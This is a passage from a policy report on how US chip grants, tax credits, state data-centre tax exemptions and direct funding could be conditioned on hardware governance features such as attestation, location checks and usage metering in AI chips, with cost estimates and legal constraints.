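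The regulation also avoids restricting the relationship between a foundry and its customers. It does not count the sale of chips as technology licensing, and it exempts technical information that a foundry gives a customer "solely for the design of integrated circuits" that the foundry will make. These exemptions kept ordinary business legal. They also mean the guardrails govern where a recipient builds and whom it works with, but barely cover what its products do after delivery.

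TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion is the most relevant to governing AI chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and has begun producing some of them in Arizona. Micron's and SK Hynix's awards are for memory, which sits beside the processor and is not used to locate it. GlobalFoundries makes chips for tasks such as managing power and routing Wi-Fi signals, according to SiliconANGLE's *GlobalFoundries shares soar 16% on strong quarterly results, guidance* (2026). Its newer optical components carry data between AI chips but do not control what those chips compute.

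Intel is the main exception, since it both designs and manufactures processors. Commerce could have asked Intel to put governance features in its own AI chips. Few buyers choose those chips over Nvidia's, so the condition would have affected only a small part of the market.

### What a factory could be made to do

A factory could give each chip a unique key during testing by writing a secret number into tiny one-time fuses, which the chip can later use to sign attestations. This works only if the designer has put the fuses and the signing circuit in the layout. Nvidia already includes both, so the requirement would change little for its chips. A test or packaging plant may also install the keys, and much of the advanced packaging for AI chips still takes place in Taiwan, outside the American factory that receives the grant.

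Keeping provenance records would probably be more useful. A foundry knows how many working processors come off each wafer, which customer ordered them and where it sent them. If it gave the government a list of serial numbers, inspectors could start the register they need to notice when a chip stops reporting. The foundry cannot track a chip after shipping it. TSMC, for example, could not have reported that a Malaysian customer's servers had ended up in Shanghai. Designers, server makers and data centres would therefore have to add every later transfer to the register.

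A foundry could also offer customers a ready-made security block, such as a tamper sensor or a protected key store, already tested on its manufacturing process. Foundries routinely offer libraries of such circuits, and a grant could pay for this one. This would lower the designer's fixed cost of developing the feature, but lost sales may matter more. In the earlier example of a designer selling a million chips, development cost $100 million and lost sales to averse buyers cost $200 million. Even if the security block eliminated the development cost, the share of sales that subsidised buyers must account for would fall only from 3.2% to 2.2%.

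A factory can refuse an order, though it cannot change a customer's chip design or make a data centre turn on a chip's features. Commerce could therefore require a grant recipient to make advanced AI chips only for designers that include specified features. If the condition covered only the Arizona plants, Nvidia could move its orders to Taiwan, and the grant would have driven production out of the United States, which paid for it. If it covered TSMC's whole group, as the limit on expansion does, designers would have few other manufacturers to choose from. But TSMC would be risking its relations with its biggest customers for a grant worth less than a month of its 2025 revenue. It would be better off returning the grant, and it could still claim the separate Section 48D tax credit for its factories.

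### What Commerce can lawfully demand

The Act lets the Secretary of Commerce sign agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate", and the guardrails regulation allows "additional terms to mitigate national security risks". Commerce has read these powers broadly. Recipients signed contracts that contained childcare plans and profit sharing, neither of which the Act mentions.

Requirements to install keys and keep provenance records would fit easily within that practice. A requirement to turn away customers would be easier to challenge in court, because it could shrink American manufacturing, which the grant programme exists to expand. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Commerce could not count on courts accepting its interpretation.

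Timing is a bigger constraint. Commerce had committed most of the $39 billion by early 2025, and the regulation lets it amend a signed agreement only "by mutual consent". It would need to offer the recipient something in return for accepting a new governance condition.

In October 2026 Commerce and GlobalFoundries agreed to amend the company's award, redirecting up to $955 million of it towards optical components and advanced packaging, and the company raised its planned investment in its New York and Vermont plants to $5 billion. The total award stayed the same, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*. A company that wants to reopen its award has a reason to accept a new term, though GlobalFoundries doesn't make AI processors.

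Careful drafting can avoid most conflicts with world trade rules. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) subsidies agreement prohibits two kinds of subsidy outright, those that depend on exporting and those that depend on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A grant could require unique keys in every AI chip a factory made without breaking either rule, but it would probably break the second if it required an American-made security component when an imported one would do.

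An anti-diversion programme could break the first rule. Its designers care mainly about chips that go abroad, so they might want to pay a factory for each governed chip it exports, which would be a prohibited export subsidy. Paying the same for governed chips sold at home would avoid the problem, but much of the money would then go to chips that are unlikely to be smuggled.

Other countries can also challenge a permitted subsidy if it harms their industries, although that risk comes mostly from the size of the grant and exists with or without a governance condition. The United States might invoke the national security exception, but WTO panels in 2022 rejected its view that it alone decides when the exception applies. Even so, enforcement is weak because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

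### What happened to Intel's conditions

Intel signed its award in November 2024, and nine months later the government turned the deal into a shareholding. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August lists $8.87 billion in payments. Of this, $5.695 billion was grant money that Commerce agreed to pay early, and the rest was for Secure Enclave, a separate CHIPS Act programme to make chips for the military. In exchange, Commerce was to receive up to 433.3 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company.

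Intel announced that the deal would eliminate the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to the $2.2 billion it had already received. The amendment that the two sides signed on 27 August ended profit sharing but kept several grounds for repayment. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date includes the full text.

| Condition | Who introduced it | After the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year limit on expansion in countries of concern | Congress | Kept |
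| Limits on joint research and licensing | Congress | Kept |
| No award money for dividends or buybacks | Congress | Kept |
| Clawback if projects are not completed | Congress | Kept, with a much weaker test of completion |
| Payment at project milestones | Commerce | Removed |
| Sharing of cash flow above set thresholds | Commerce | Removed |
| Workforce policies beyond what the law requires | Commerce | Removed |
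| Reporting under the award's own schedule | Commerce | Removed |

The amendment kept the completion clawback but left it with little practical effect. Under the new definition, Intel's projects are complete once its eligible spending across all of them equals the maximum award of $7.865 billion, and Intel certified in the same deal that it had already spent at least that much. Two other remaining terms, on worker commitments and on dealings with prohibited persons, apply only until completion, so on a plain reading they may have lapsed as soon as the amendment took effect.

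In Intel's award, Commerce gave up terms it had introduced itself and kept those that Congress had written into law. A governance condition added under the Secretary's general power would also be Commerce's own term, so a company could ask a later administration to drop it. This is only one award, and Intel's financial trouble may have won it unusual treatment. Still, a governance condition is more likely to last for the life of a chip if it is in the statute.

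The shares gave the government no additional way to influence Intel's products. Its stake is passive, with no seat on the board and no special right to information, and the Commerce Department must vote with the board on most matters. The government also now gains when Intel sells more chips, so it has a small financial reason to oppose any feature that deters customers. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

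### Later deals, and a buyback

Commerce has continued to take shares in companies. In December 2025 it agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for chipmaking machines, for a stake. GlobalFoundries (2026) announced in July that it expected a $300 million research award and that Commerce would receive about 1% of the company under a separate agreement. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* reports that Commerce was to take a stake of about 4% at the time of the October amendment. Recipients will make only limited concessions for a given grant, and Commerce has lately been asking for equity.

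The GlobalFoundries award also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a recipient is keeping its promises. NIST's page on the award mentions "certain conditions on buybacks for a period of 5 years". In February 2026, less than two years after the final award, the company announced a $500 million buyback programme.

The buyback programme did not necessarily breach the award's conditions. NIST's page does not spell them out, and they may allow some buybacks. GlobalFoundries (2026) said that the programme ran for an initial 12 months and did not oblige it to buy any particular number of shares. Commerce evidently saw no serious problem, since it amended the award with the company eight months later. But an outsider cannot tell whether the condition permitted the buyback, limited it or no longer applied. If the public description of a governance condition were equally vague, researchers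 could not measure whether the condition had changed anything.

The Act's own rule on buybacks is weak for the simpler reason that money is interchangeable. A company can spend its grant on a clean room it would have built anyway, then use the freed cash to buy back its own shares. A governance condition on "chips made with CHIPS funds" would fail in the same way.

### Europe's conditions

No chip factory grant in any country is publicly known to require governance features in AI chips. Many award contracts are confidential, so an unreported requirement could exist. Ebrahimi wrote in 2023 that no other chip-producing country had even tied its chip subsidies to national-security compliance as the United States had.

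The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 is mainly about supply. National governments pay most of the aid, and the European Commission must approve it. A factory that seeks special status under the Act must be the first of its kind in Europe, commit to further investment in new generations of chips, and prioritize orders for critical sectors if the Commission activates the Act's crisis powers. The Commission has also required some companies to share unexpectedly high profits as a condition of approving national aid. These terms affect who gets chips and when, but not how buyers can use them.

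The same mismatch exists in Europe. The TSMC-led factory in Dresden, for which Germany promised about €5 billion, will make older types of chip for cars and industry, so even a strict governance condition there would not cover AI processors. The EU's planned revision of its Chips Act, often called Chips Act 2.0, could matter more if it directs substantial aid to chip designers, because they can specify a chip's governance features. However, few European designers yet make the data-centre processors that those features would be meant to govern.

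## Conditions on tax credits for factories and data centres

When Intel renegotiated its grant, Commerce could drop the terms because it had written them. No official could drop the conditions on a tax credit, because Congress writes them into the tax code, and any company that meets them can claim the credit. A governance condition in the code would last until Congress repealed it, but it would also be slow to change when a new kind of chip appeared. The government also could not withhold the credit from companies that would have met the condition without it, unless the law excluded them.

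The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, must also be able to check whether the condition is met. Its auditors can read invoices and establish when a machine was first used. They don't have the expertise to determine whether a chip's firmware still responds to a trusted server, so another body would have to check this and report the result to them.

### The factory credit

The CHIPS Act created a tax credit, Section 48D, alongside its grants. A company that builds a plant mainly to make chips or chipmaking equipment can claim 35% of its qualifying investment. The rate was 25% until Congress raised it in July 2025 for property that enters use in 2026 or later, according to Counsel Stack's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*. If the credit exceeds the company's tax bill, the Treasury pays the difference in cash. A chipmaker that invests $10 billion and owes $1 billion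 in tax would pay no tax and receive $2.5 billion.

A project qualifies only if construction begins by 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight explain that a company can meet the deadline by doing significant physical work, such as pouring foundations, or by spending at least 5% of the final cost. If it then brings the plant into use by the end of 2036, it does not have to prove that it kept building. If Congress attached a governance condition to projects starting in 2027, plants that broke ground in 2026 could keep earning unconditional credits for a decade.

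Section 48D already contains one national-security condition, which closely resembles the grant guardrails' ten-year limit on expansion in countries of concern. Under Section 48D, the ten years start when the company brings its American property into use. A company that breaks the limit with a significant deal must repay the whole credit (known as recapture), though Parker Tax Publishing notes an exception for certain expansions. The company avoids recapture if it stops or abandons the deal within 45 days of a notice from the Treasury, according to EY (2024).

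The Treasury decides which deals are significant in coordination with the Commerce and Defense Departments. This is a useful precedent for a governance condition, which would also need expertise the IRS lacks. But the IRS (2024) took more than two years after the Act became law to publish the final regulations, including the recapture rule, and Nvidia can release a new generation of chips in that time.

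### The extension debate

Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states house major Samsung and TSMC plants, introduced a bill on 19 November 2026 to extend the construction deadline by five years. The bill, S.5809, went to the Finance Committee, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the deadline extended to 2032, a year later than the bill proposes.

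The Senate Finance Committee's leaders, Republican Mike Crapo and Democrat Ron Wyden, had already backed an extension. They called the credit "a critical tool for strengthening domestic semiconductor supply chains" in the committee's statement *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, issued on 5 August according to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*.

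Congress had not passed an extension by late November. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) suggested that a deal to fund the government beyond 11 December could include one, but that there was little urgency, since Congress often lets a tax provision expire and then renews it retroactively. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, may also prefer to wait. The same analysis says a plain extension is easier to pass than one that changes the credit.

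A governance condition would be a substantial change, and it would span the jurisdictions of two committees. The Finance Committee writes tax law, while the Banking Committee handles export controls, including the Chip Security Act. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren will chair Banking from January. She wants exported chips to carry tags showing where they go, according to Eastland, but she has objected to giving AI companies tax credits.

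### Paying designers and data centres instead

Designers, not factories, decide what features go into an AI chip. In May 2026, 18 trade associations asked Congress to extend Section 48D and expand it to chip design and other research. Their *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026) argues that the United States is one of the few major chipmaking regions without a tax incentive aimed at design. The letter offers no conditions in return.

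A condition on a design credit could give chip designers a strong incentive to include the feature. In the earlier example, adding it to a million chips cost the designer $320 million, including profit lost when buyers averse to the feature cancelled orders. A 35% credit on $1 billion of design spending is worth $350 million, so a designer that had to include the feature to claim the credit would be $30 million better off doing so. A government laboratory could check compliance by testing a sample of each chip model, which is far easier than inspecting every data centre. Somebody would still have to get operators to use the feature.

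OpenAI asked for a credit that could reach those operators. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, its chief global affairs officer urged the government to extend eligibility to "AI server production; and AI data centers", along with grid equipment and the chip supply chain (Lehane, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the request that November, according to Business Day's *OpenAI's Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit* (2025).

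Conditions on a tax credit for server production would apply to assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro, which have little say over governance features. Conditions on a credit for data centres could apply to the hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI developers that buy and run the chips. If the data-centre credit followed Section 48D, it would cover equipment integral to the facility's operation, which in an AI data centre would include the servers.

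Warren challenged the request in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, asking the White House how it would ensure that the money supported American jobs and supply chains "rather than subsidizing Big Tech". Congress has not granted OpenAI's request, and opinion has since moved against data centres, so a new federal credit for servers looks unlikely for now. A condition for one is still worth drafting, because Congress or a state could attach much the same terms to tax relief that data centres already receive.

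### A condition for a server credit

A workable condition would leave the technical checks to Commerce and give the IRS a certificate to match against each claim.

| Term | Draft |
| --- | --- |
| Eligible chips | Models and firmware versions on a list that Commerce updates at least once a year |
| What the operator certifies | The serial number and device key of every AI chip in the server, and that the required governance features are on |
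| Who checks | An auditor approved by Commerce collects signed reports from the chips; the IRS confirms that the claim matches a valid certificate |
| Duration | Five years from the server's first use |
| Grace period | 45 days to restore missing reports or document a broken chip |
| Recapture | Server by server, if reports stop, the operator turns off a required feature, or the server leaves its site without a recorded transfer |

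A pending House bill, the SEMI Investment Act, contains a model for the list. It would extend the Section 48D credit through 2031 and expand it to cover the materials that go into chips. The Treasury and Commerce would publish yearly lists of qualifying materials, with a faster review for new technologies, according to Office of Rep. Fitzpatrick's *Fitzpatrick, Boyle Launch Bipartisan SEMI Act to Reassert U.S. Control* (2025). A list of chips could work the same way, so Congress would not need to amend the tax code for every firmware update.

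Federal investment credits generally exclude property that a company uses mainly abroad, so a credit for servers would be better suited to overseeing domestic use than to stopping chips from being diverted. Commerce could begin by requiring attestation, which Nvidia's chips already support, and add usage metering once at least two chip designers sell it. If Commerce required metering sooner, the credit might favour a single supplier or have no eligible claimants.

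The reports should go to Commerce, not the IRS. American law keeps tax returns confidential, and the IRS can share them with other agencies only where Congress has allowed it. If operators submitted their chip records as part of a tax return, the officials who oversee AI developers might never see them.

Holland & Knight note that under Section 48D one company can own qualifying equipment that serves another company's plant. Similarly, a finance company might own a server and claim the credit while a neocloud operates it. The owner would face recapture if the neocloud stopped reporting, so it would have to write the reporting duty into the lease.

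Recapture could follow the older general rule for investment credits. Under the provision that PolicyRisk reproduces, a company must repay some or all of its credit if it disposes of the property, or the property stops qualifying, within five years. It repays the full credit if this happens in the first year, and the share falls by 20 percentage points after each full year. Applying the rule to each server separately would keep the penalty in proportion to the breach, unlike full recovery of a grant.

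A 35% credit on a $600,000 server with eight AI chips would be worth $210,000, or $26,250 per chip. If the operator switched off the server's governance features after two full years, it would owe 60% of the credit, or $126,000. After four full years, it would owe $42,000.

The credit is far larger than governance alone would require. The neocloud with secretive customers in the earlier example needed $700 per chip to accept governed hardware. Filling a market of one million chips with such servers would cost the Treasury $26.25 billion. Even if the credit persuaded the buyers of all 100,000 chips that would otherwise be ungoverned, each additional governed chip would cost $262,500. But if Congress wanted to subsidise data centres anyway, the condition would add little cost beyond checking compliance.

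A bonus of one percentage point for governed servers would be much cheaper. It would pay $6,000 per server, or $750 per chip, which is just enough for the neocloud. Getting the neocloud to keep the features on is harder, because it gains $3,200 per server, or $400 per chip, by switching them off soon after it claims. If inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing, the neocloud's expected loss is $63,000 per server when the full credit is at stake, but only $1,800 when just the bonus is. The bonus would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded about 53%. Automatic reports could raise the chance that high, because an auditor would see when they stopped.

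The full credit also makes it costly to keep some chips out of the programme. An operator could run sensitive work on servers it hadn't claimed the credit for, but it would give up $210,000 per server. With the bonus, it would give up only $6,000 per server, and some AI developers would probably pay that for privacy.

### Relief that data centres already receive

More than 35 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax or offer a similar tax break, according to Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*. The tax is often 6 or 7%, and companies replace their servers every few years, so the exemption still saves them money long after a data centre opens. A condition on the exemption could therefore apply to each new generation of chips.

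Texas has one of the costliest exemptions. Without it, the state's 6.25% sales tax would add $37,500 to the price of the $600,000 server, or nearly $4,700 per chip. To qualify, a data centre must cover at least 100,000 square feet, invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay above the local average. It can then buy equipment and electricity free of state sales tax for up to 15 years, or 20 years if the project is larger.

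Cobler and Mahajan (2026) reported in April that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres cost the state over $1 billion a year and would soon be the most expensive in the country (*Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). State officials now expect it to cost $3.3 billion in the 2028–29 budget period, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. The original estimate was $14.6 million for 2014–15.

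The same article reports that Texas has certified 138 data centres, 59 of them in 2026. Auditors have reviewed 20 and found that six did not meet the requirements. They may have started with doubtful cases, so the failure rate across all 138 could be lower. But floor space, investment and jobs are much easier to verify than firmware, so a state that struggled to check them would need outside help to check governance features.

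Texas may repeal the exemption before it could add a governance condition. Legislators filed at least five repeal bills on 9 November 2026, and 23 of the Senate's 31 members and members-elect signed on to one of them that day. According to its sponsor, that bill would also end existing certificates. A House bill would let them run until they expired, so a large data centre certified in 2026 could keep buying tax-free servers into the 2040s. If a governance condition spared existing certificates, that data centre could avoid it for just as long.

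Other states are also cutting back:

- Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original estimate. The governor paused new applications in May 2026, according to Mint's *States that gave data centres billions in tax breaks*.
- Virginia introduced a tax on data centres' electricity but kept its equipment exemption, which Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, describes.
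- New Jersey cancelled the remaining $250 million of a $500 million data-centre tax credit that it had approved in 2024.
- Washington's governor proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year. Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, reports that he also wants operators to disclose their water and energy use.
- Wisconsin's exemption requires certification by a state development agency. Both main candidates for governor in 2026 supported ending it, according to Isthmus' *How Wisconsin’s data center tax break came to be*.

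These disputes are about lost revenue, electricity and water, and the reported proposals include no conditions on the chips. A legislature looking for a compromise could keep the exemption only for governed hardware. However, industry executives say the exemptions help determine where a data centre is built. If Texas imposed a chip condition and another state offered the same exemption without one, a company could avoid the condition by building in the other state. To prevent this, states would have to act together or Congress would have to legislate.

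Congress could also attach conditions to full expensing, which it restored in 2025. Full expensing lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the cost at about $363 billion over ten years across all industries. The company deducts the same total either way, so it gains only from deducting sooner. For the $600,000 server, at a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, the gain is about $15,600, or $1,950 per chip.

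Congress could allow the immediate deduction for AI servers only if they contained governed hardware. The neocloud would accept, since the deduction's $1,950 benefit exceeds its $700 shortfall. If owners who later switched off the features lost the whole gain, a 30% chance of detection would put $4,680 per server at risk, more than the $3,200 they would save by switching them off. The government would create no new subsidy, and owners that refused governed hardware would pay more tax in the early years.

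Attaching conditions to a larger deduction works best on profitable companies, especially the hyperscalers. A company with no taxable profit gets little immediate benefit from the deduction. Warren's letter cites a loss of $13.5 billion at OpenAI in the first half of 2025, and neoclouds that borrow heavily to expand may not owe much tax either. To reach these companies, the government would have to offer a credit that the Treasury pays in cash, or require their profitable landlords and customers to pass the conditions on to them.

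### Would the investment have happened anyway?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the chip credit, argued in November 2026 that most of it rewards investment that companies would have made anyway. Its review of company filings found at least 28 listed companies that had claimed the credit or expected to. Nineteen gave figures, totalling at least $14.7 billion, of which Intel accounted for $9.9 billion. The filings cannot show what those companies would have done without the credit.

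Cato's argument therefore rests mainly on timing. Early in 2021, companies were spending about $7 billion a year building factories for computers, electronics and electrical equipment, a category that includes battery plants. By the time the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, the yearly rate had reached $45 billion. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020, and Intel broke ground on its own in September 2021. Cato also cites Jack Salmon's finding that, of the grant money he could match to projects, 65% went to projects announced before the Act became law, and 27% to projects announced before the bill was introduced.

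Announcing a factory before the credit became law is weaker evidence than it seems that a company would have built without it. TSMC's 2020 statement cited a commitment of support from the federal government, and the company planned to spend $12 billion at the time, a figure that had grown to $165 billion by 2025. Cato replies that companies expecting a subsidy should have waited, because the credit excluded spending before the law took effect. But a company that broke ground in 2021 could still claim the credit for most of its equipment, because it would buy that equipment later, and equipment makes up most of a factory's cost.

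The industry's evidence is no better. In their letter, the trade associations say that the credit "has catalyzed over $640 billion in investments", but they concede in a footnote that not all of this investment is eligible. By late November 2026, announced plans had passed $825 billion. These totals include every announcement since the Act, whatever prompted it, and companies can cancel plans. Companies would have built some of these factories without any credit, to meet demand for AI chips.

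There seems to be no independent estimate of how much investment the credit itself caused. Salmon's split allows a rough calculation of what the Treasury spends per dollar of new investment. If 65% of credited investment would have happened anyway, each credited dollar would include 35 cents of new investment and earn a 35-cent credit, so the Treasury would spend a dollar for each new dollar invested. If all the investment were new, it would spend 35 cents. The total cost is also uncertain. Cato reads the official estimates as implying more than $70 billion under current law and considers a campaign group's figure of $205.6 billion too high.

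When a tax credit prompts little additional investment, it is a poor subsidy, but a condition on it has more force because a company that would have built anyway loses the full 35% by refusing. The factory credit gives Congress this leverage mostly over companies that cannot put governance features into AI chips. A data centre credit would give it leverage over the companies that buy the chips, and they are buying so many that most would probably continue without a new credit. Congress would gain much the same leverage over the profitable ones, at far lower cost, by attaching the condition to the deduction they already take.

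## Paying for the features themselves

Governments can attach conditions to grants and tax credits that they already fund for other reasons. They can also pay for a governance feature directly, by funding its development or covering the extra cost of each governed chip. The cost depends mostly on the feature. A location check in software might cost a few dollars per chip if the expense is spread over enough chips, while a tamper-resistant hardware module could cost hundreds of dollars per chip at any volume.

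### Where the money goes

The designer pays some costs once for each chip design. Others arise with every chip, and a few continue as long as the chips run.

| Cost | How often it arises | Location check in software | Tamper-resistant module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and testing | Once per chip design | Small | Large, with a long lead time |
| Chip area and parts | Every chip | None | Extra circuits, sensors and a protective casing |
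| Firmware | Once, then updates | Small | Larger, because a flaw could stop the chip working |
| Verification servers | Every year | Essential | Essential if the module reports to an outside party |
| Certification | Once per design, and again after major changes | Mostly a software review | Also laboratory attempts to break in |
| Buyer's integration work | Once per site, then upkeep | Network access and staff time | The same, plus new repair procedures |
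| Lost performance | As long as the chip runs | Close to none | Unknown |

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates the cost of the software version at under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers. Both ends of that range come to $25,000 per server a year, so the estimate is apparently a flat cost multiplied by a rough guess at the number of servers. The firmware figure looks low for software that has to withstand smugglers with physical access to the chip, since it would pay for only a few engineers for a year. But even ten times as much would be a small sum for a large chip designer.

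The software is cheap because a location check builds on attestations the chips can already produce. Working prototypes run on H100s, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. A deployed system, though, would have to work on every customer's network. CSIS points out that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no internet connection, and that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply may have an innocent explanation. Setting up the connections and investigating missing replies adds to the cost. If the set-up costs $200,000 per site, it adds $2 per chip at a site with 100,000 chips and $200 per chip at a site with 1,000, which puts small neoclouds at a disadvantage.

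Published estimates for hardware features tend to be in transistors and years, not dollars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a metering design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The silicon would cost very little, but if the blocks displaced circuits that do useful work and slowed the chip by 0.5%, the buyer of a $40,000 chip would lose about $200 worth of computing. These figures describe a design on paper, and Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip metering.

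A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof casing with the AI chip to check every instruction and all the data going in and out. These checks could slow the chip, but Ansari found no published work on how much. The cheapest way to meter use would be to adapt the performance counters already in H100s. Those counters exist for debugging and operators can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari rates this approach the weakest against a determined cheater. It might still be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative hyperscaler.

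After an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) listed cost, effects on operations and lead time among the open challenges for every mechanism covered in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Any precise price quoted today for a tamper-resistant AI chip is a guess.

### The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million

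The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the bill passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March would cost $12 million over 2026–2031. The money would pay for ten more staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports. Congress would have to approve it separately. The estimate includes nothing for verification servers, which on CSIS's figures would cost up to $62.5 million over five years if BIS had to run them.

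The estimate also contains a figure of $214 million a year for private companies, which relates only to the cost of answering information requests, not to the bill's full cost to industry. The bill would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing an export licence to give the Commerce Department information on request. The Congressional Budget Office expects them to have this information already, and concludes that answering the requests would cost less than $214 million. That figure is the legal threshold for a costly mandate, so the true cost could be a small fraction of it.

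The estimate leaves out the cost to exporters such as Nvidia of fitting governance features to exported chips. Exporters have no right to a licence, so the law on mandates does not count a condition for getting one as a mandate.

The bill itself may lead to better figures. Huizenga's June version would have Commerce analyse the potential costs of the security mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days, or by July 2027 if the President signs the bill in December. For any stronger mechanisms it considers later, Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. That estimate matters as much as the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because a $700 module is a poor purchase if a smuggler can disable it for $50.

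### How volume changes the price

Suppose a designer spends $200 million once to develop a feature. Spread over 5 million chips priced at $40,000 each, the cost is $40 per chip, or 0.1% of the price. Spread over 100,000 chips, it is $2,000 per chip, or 5%.

Costs that come with every chip don't shrink this way. The table below compares a location check with a tamper-resistant module. The location check's costs are CSIS's upper figures of $1 million for firmware and $12.5 million a year for servers, over five years. The module's figures are invented: $200 million for development, $300 per chip for parts and assembly, and a 1% loss of performance, worth $400 per chip.

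| Chips sold | Location check, per chip | Tamper-resistant module, per chip | Development as a share of the module's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $635 | $2,700 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | $64 | $900 | 22% |
| 5,000,000 | $13 | $740 | 5% |

If the government paid for all the development, a start-up selling 100,000 chips would save most of the module's cost, but a designer selling 5 million would save only $40 of the $740 cost per chip. Development grants help small designers most, but the chips that smugglers want come mainly from Nvidia. For a designer of Nvidia's size, research money may be best spent on reducing how much the module slows the chip. If the slowdown were 5% instead of 1%, it alone would cost $2,000 per chip.

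### Six ways to pay

| Instrument | What the government pays for | When it pays | Obstacle it removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research grant | The work of engineers and laboratories | Before anyone knows whether the design will succeed | Technical uncertainty |
| Prize | A proven result, such as a successful attack on a chip | After somebody achieves it | Poor evidence about how secure a feature is |
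| Free reference design | A tested circuit and firmware that any designer can copy | Before designers adopt it | Repeated development costs |
| Shared certification | Part of the laboratory's fees | When a design is ready for testing | Buyers' inability to judge the feature themselves |
| Per-chip rebate | Some or all of the extra cost of a governed chip | On installation, or in instalments | Recurring costs |
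| Advance market commitment | Finished chips that meet a specification | On delivery | Designers' doubts that anyone will buy |

Aarne and colleagues want NIST to work with industry and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help fund research outside the leading chip companies. Their example is tamper-proof casings, a good choice because an independent laboratory can build one and attack it without seeing Nvidia's circuit designs. A guarantee processor has to fit closely with a particular company's chip, so an outside laboratory could do less of the work, and the chip's designer might never adopt the result.

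Some government grants fund work related to governance features but not the features themselves. NIST announced up to $34 million for OBSIDIA Semiconductors to develop systems that identify counterfeit and malicious components, in order to make AI supply chains traceable. The systems could help an inspector confirm that a chip arriving at a data centre is genuine, but they would not locate the chip a year later. Research on FlexHEG has come largely from non-profits and universities. James Petrie, who leads much of it, was at the non-profit Future of Life Institute when he worked on the O'Gara report.

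Private companies have paid for most of the work on open "root of trust" designs. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks the rest of the firmware at start-up. Google launched the open-source OpenTitan project with several partners in 2019, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a similar design, Caliptra, in 2022. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend using one of the two for the guarantee processor. A government that wanted a free reference design could build on OpenTitan or Caliptra and pay only for the missing features, such as usage metering for AI chips.

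Prizes would help most with security. Aarne and colleagues suggest starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips. If a smuggler could use an attack to divert 10,000 chips at a profit of $10,000 each, the attack would be worth $100 million, so an unclaimed prize of $1 million would be only weak evidence that nobody knows how to do it. If someone claimed the prize, that would be much more informative, and the designer could fix the flaw before millions more chips went on sale.

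Shared certification, like development grants, would mainly benefit small designers, because they have fewer chips over which to spread a fixed cost. A $5 million round of testing comes to $50 per chip for a company that sells 100,000 chips and $1 per chip for one that sells 5 million. Laboratories would also need a standard to test against. CSIS recommends that NIST review the technology before Congress requires it, partly to separate workable products from start-ups' unproven claims. The same review could produce the standard.

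Rebates are by far the most expensive option. Covering the full $740 for 5 million modules would cost $3.7 billion, and some of the money would go to buyers who would not have needed a rebate. But of the six instruments, only a rebate pays for parts and lost performance on every chip, wherever it is sold. If those costs are high, cheaper programmes will probably produce designs that nobody uses.

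A government could run the servers for location verification itself, providing a network that works with any designer's chips at a cost of up to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia can already locate GPUs through its own software, but an independent network would let BIS check Nvidia's results and would spare smaller designers from building their own. CSIS cautions that no such network exists and that creating one would take a lot of international coordination. Foreign operators might also be reluctant to let their chips communicate with servers that the US government controls.

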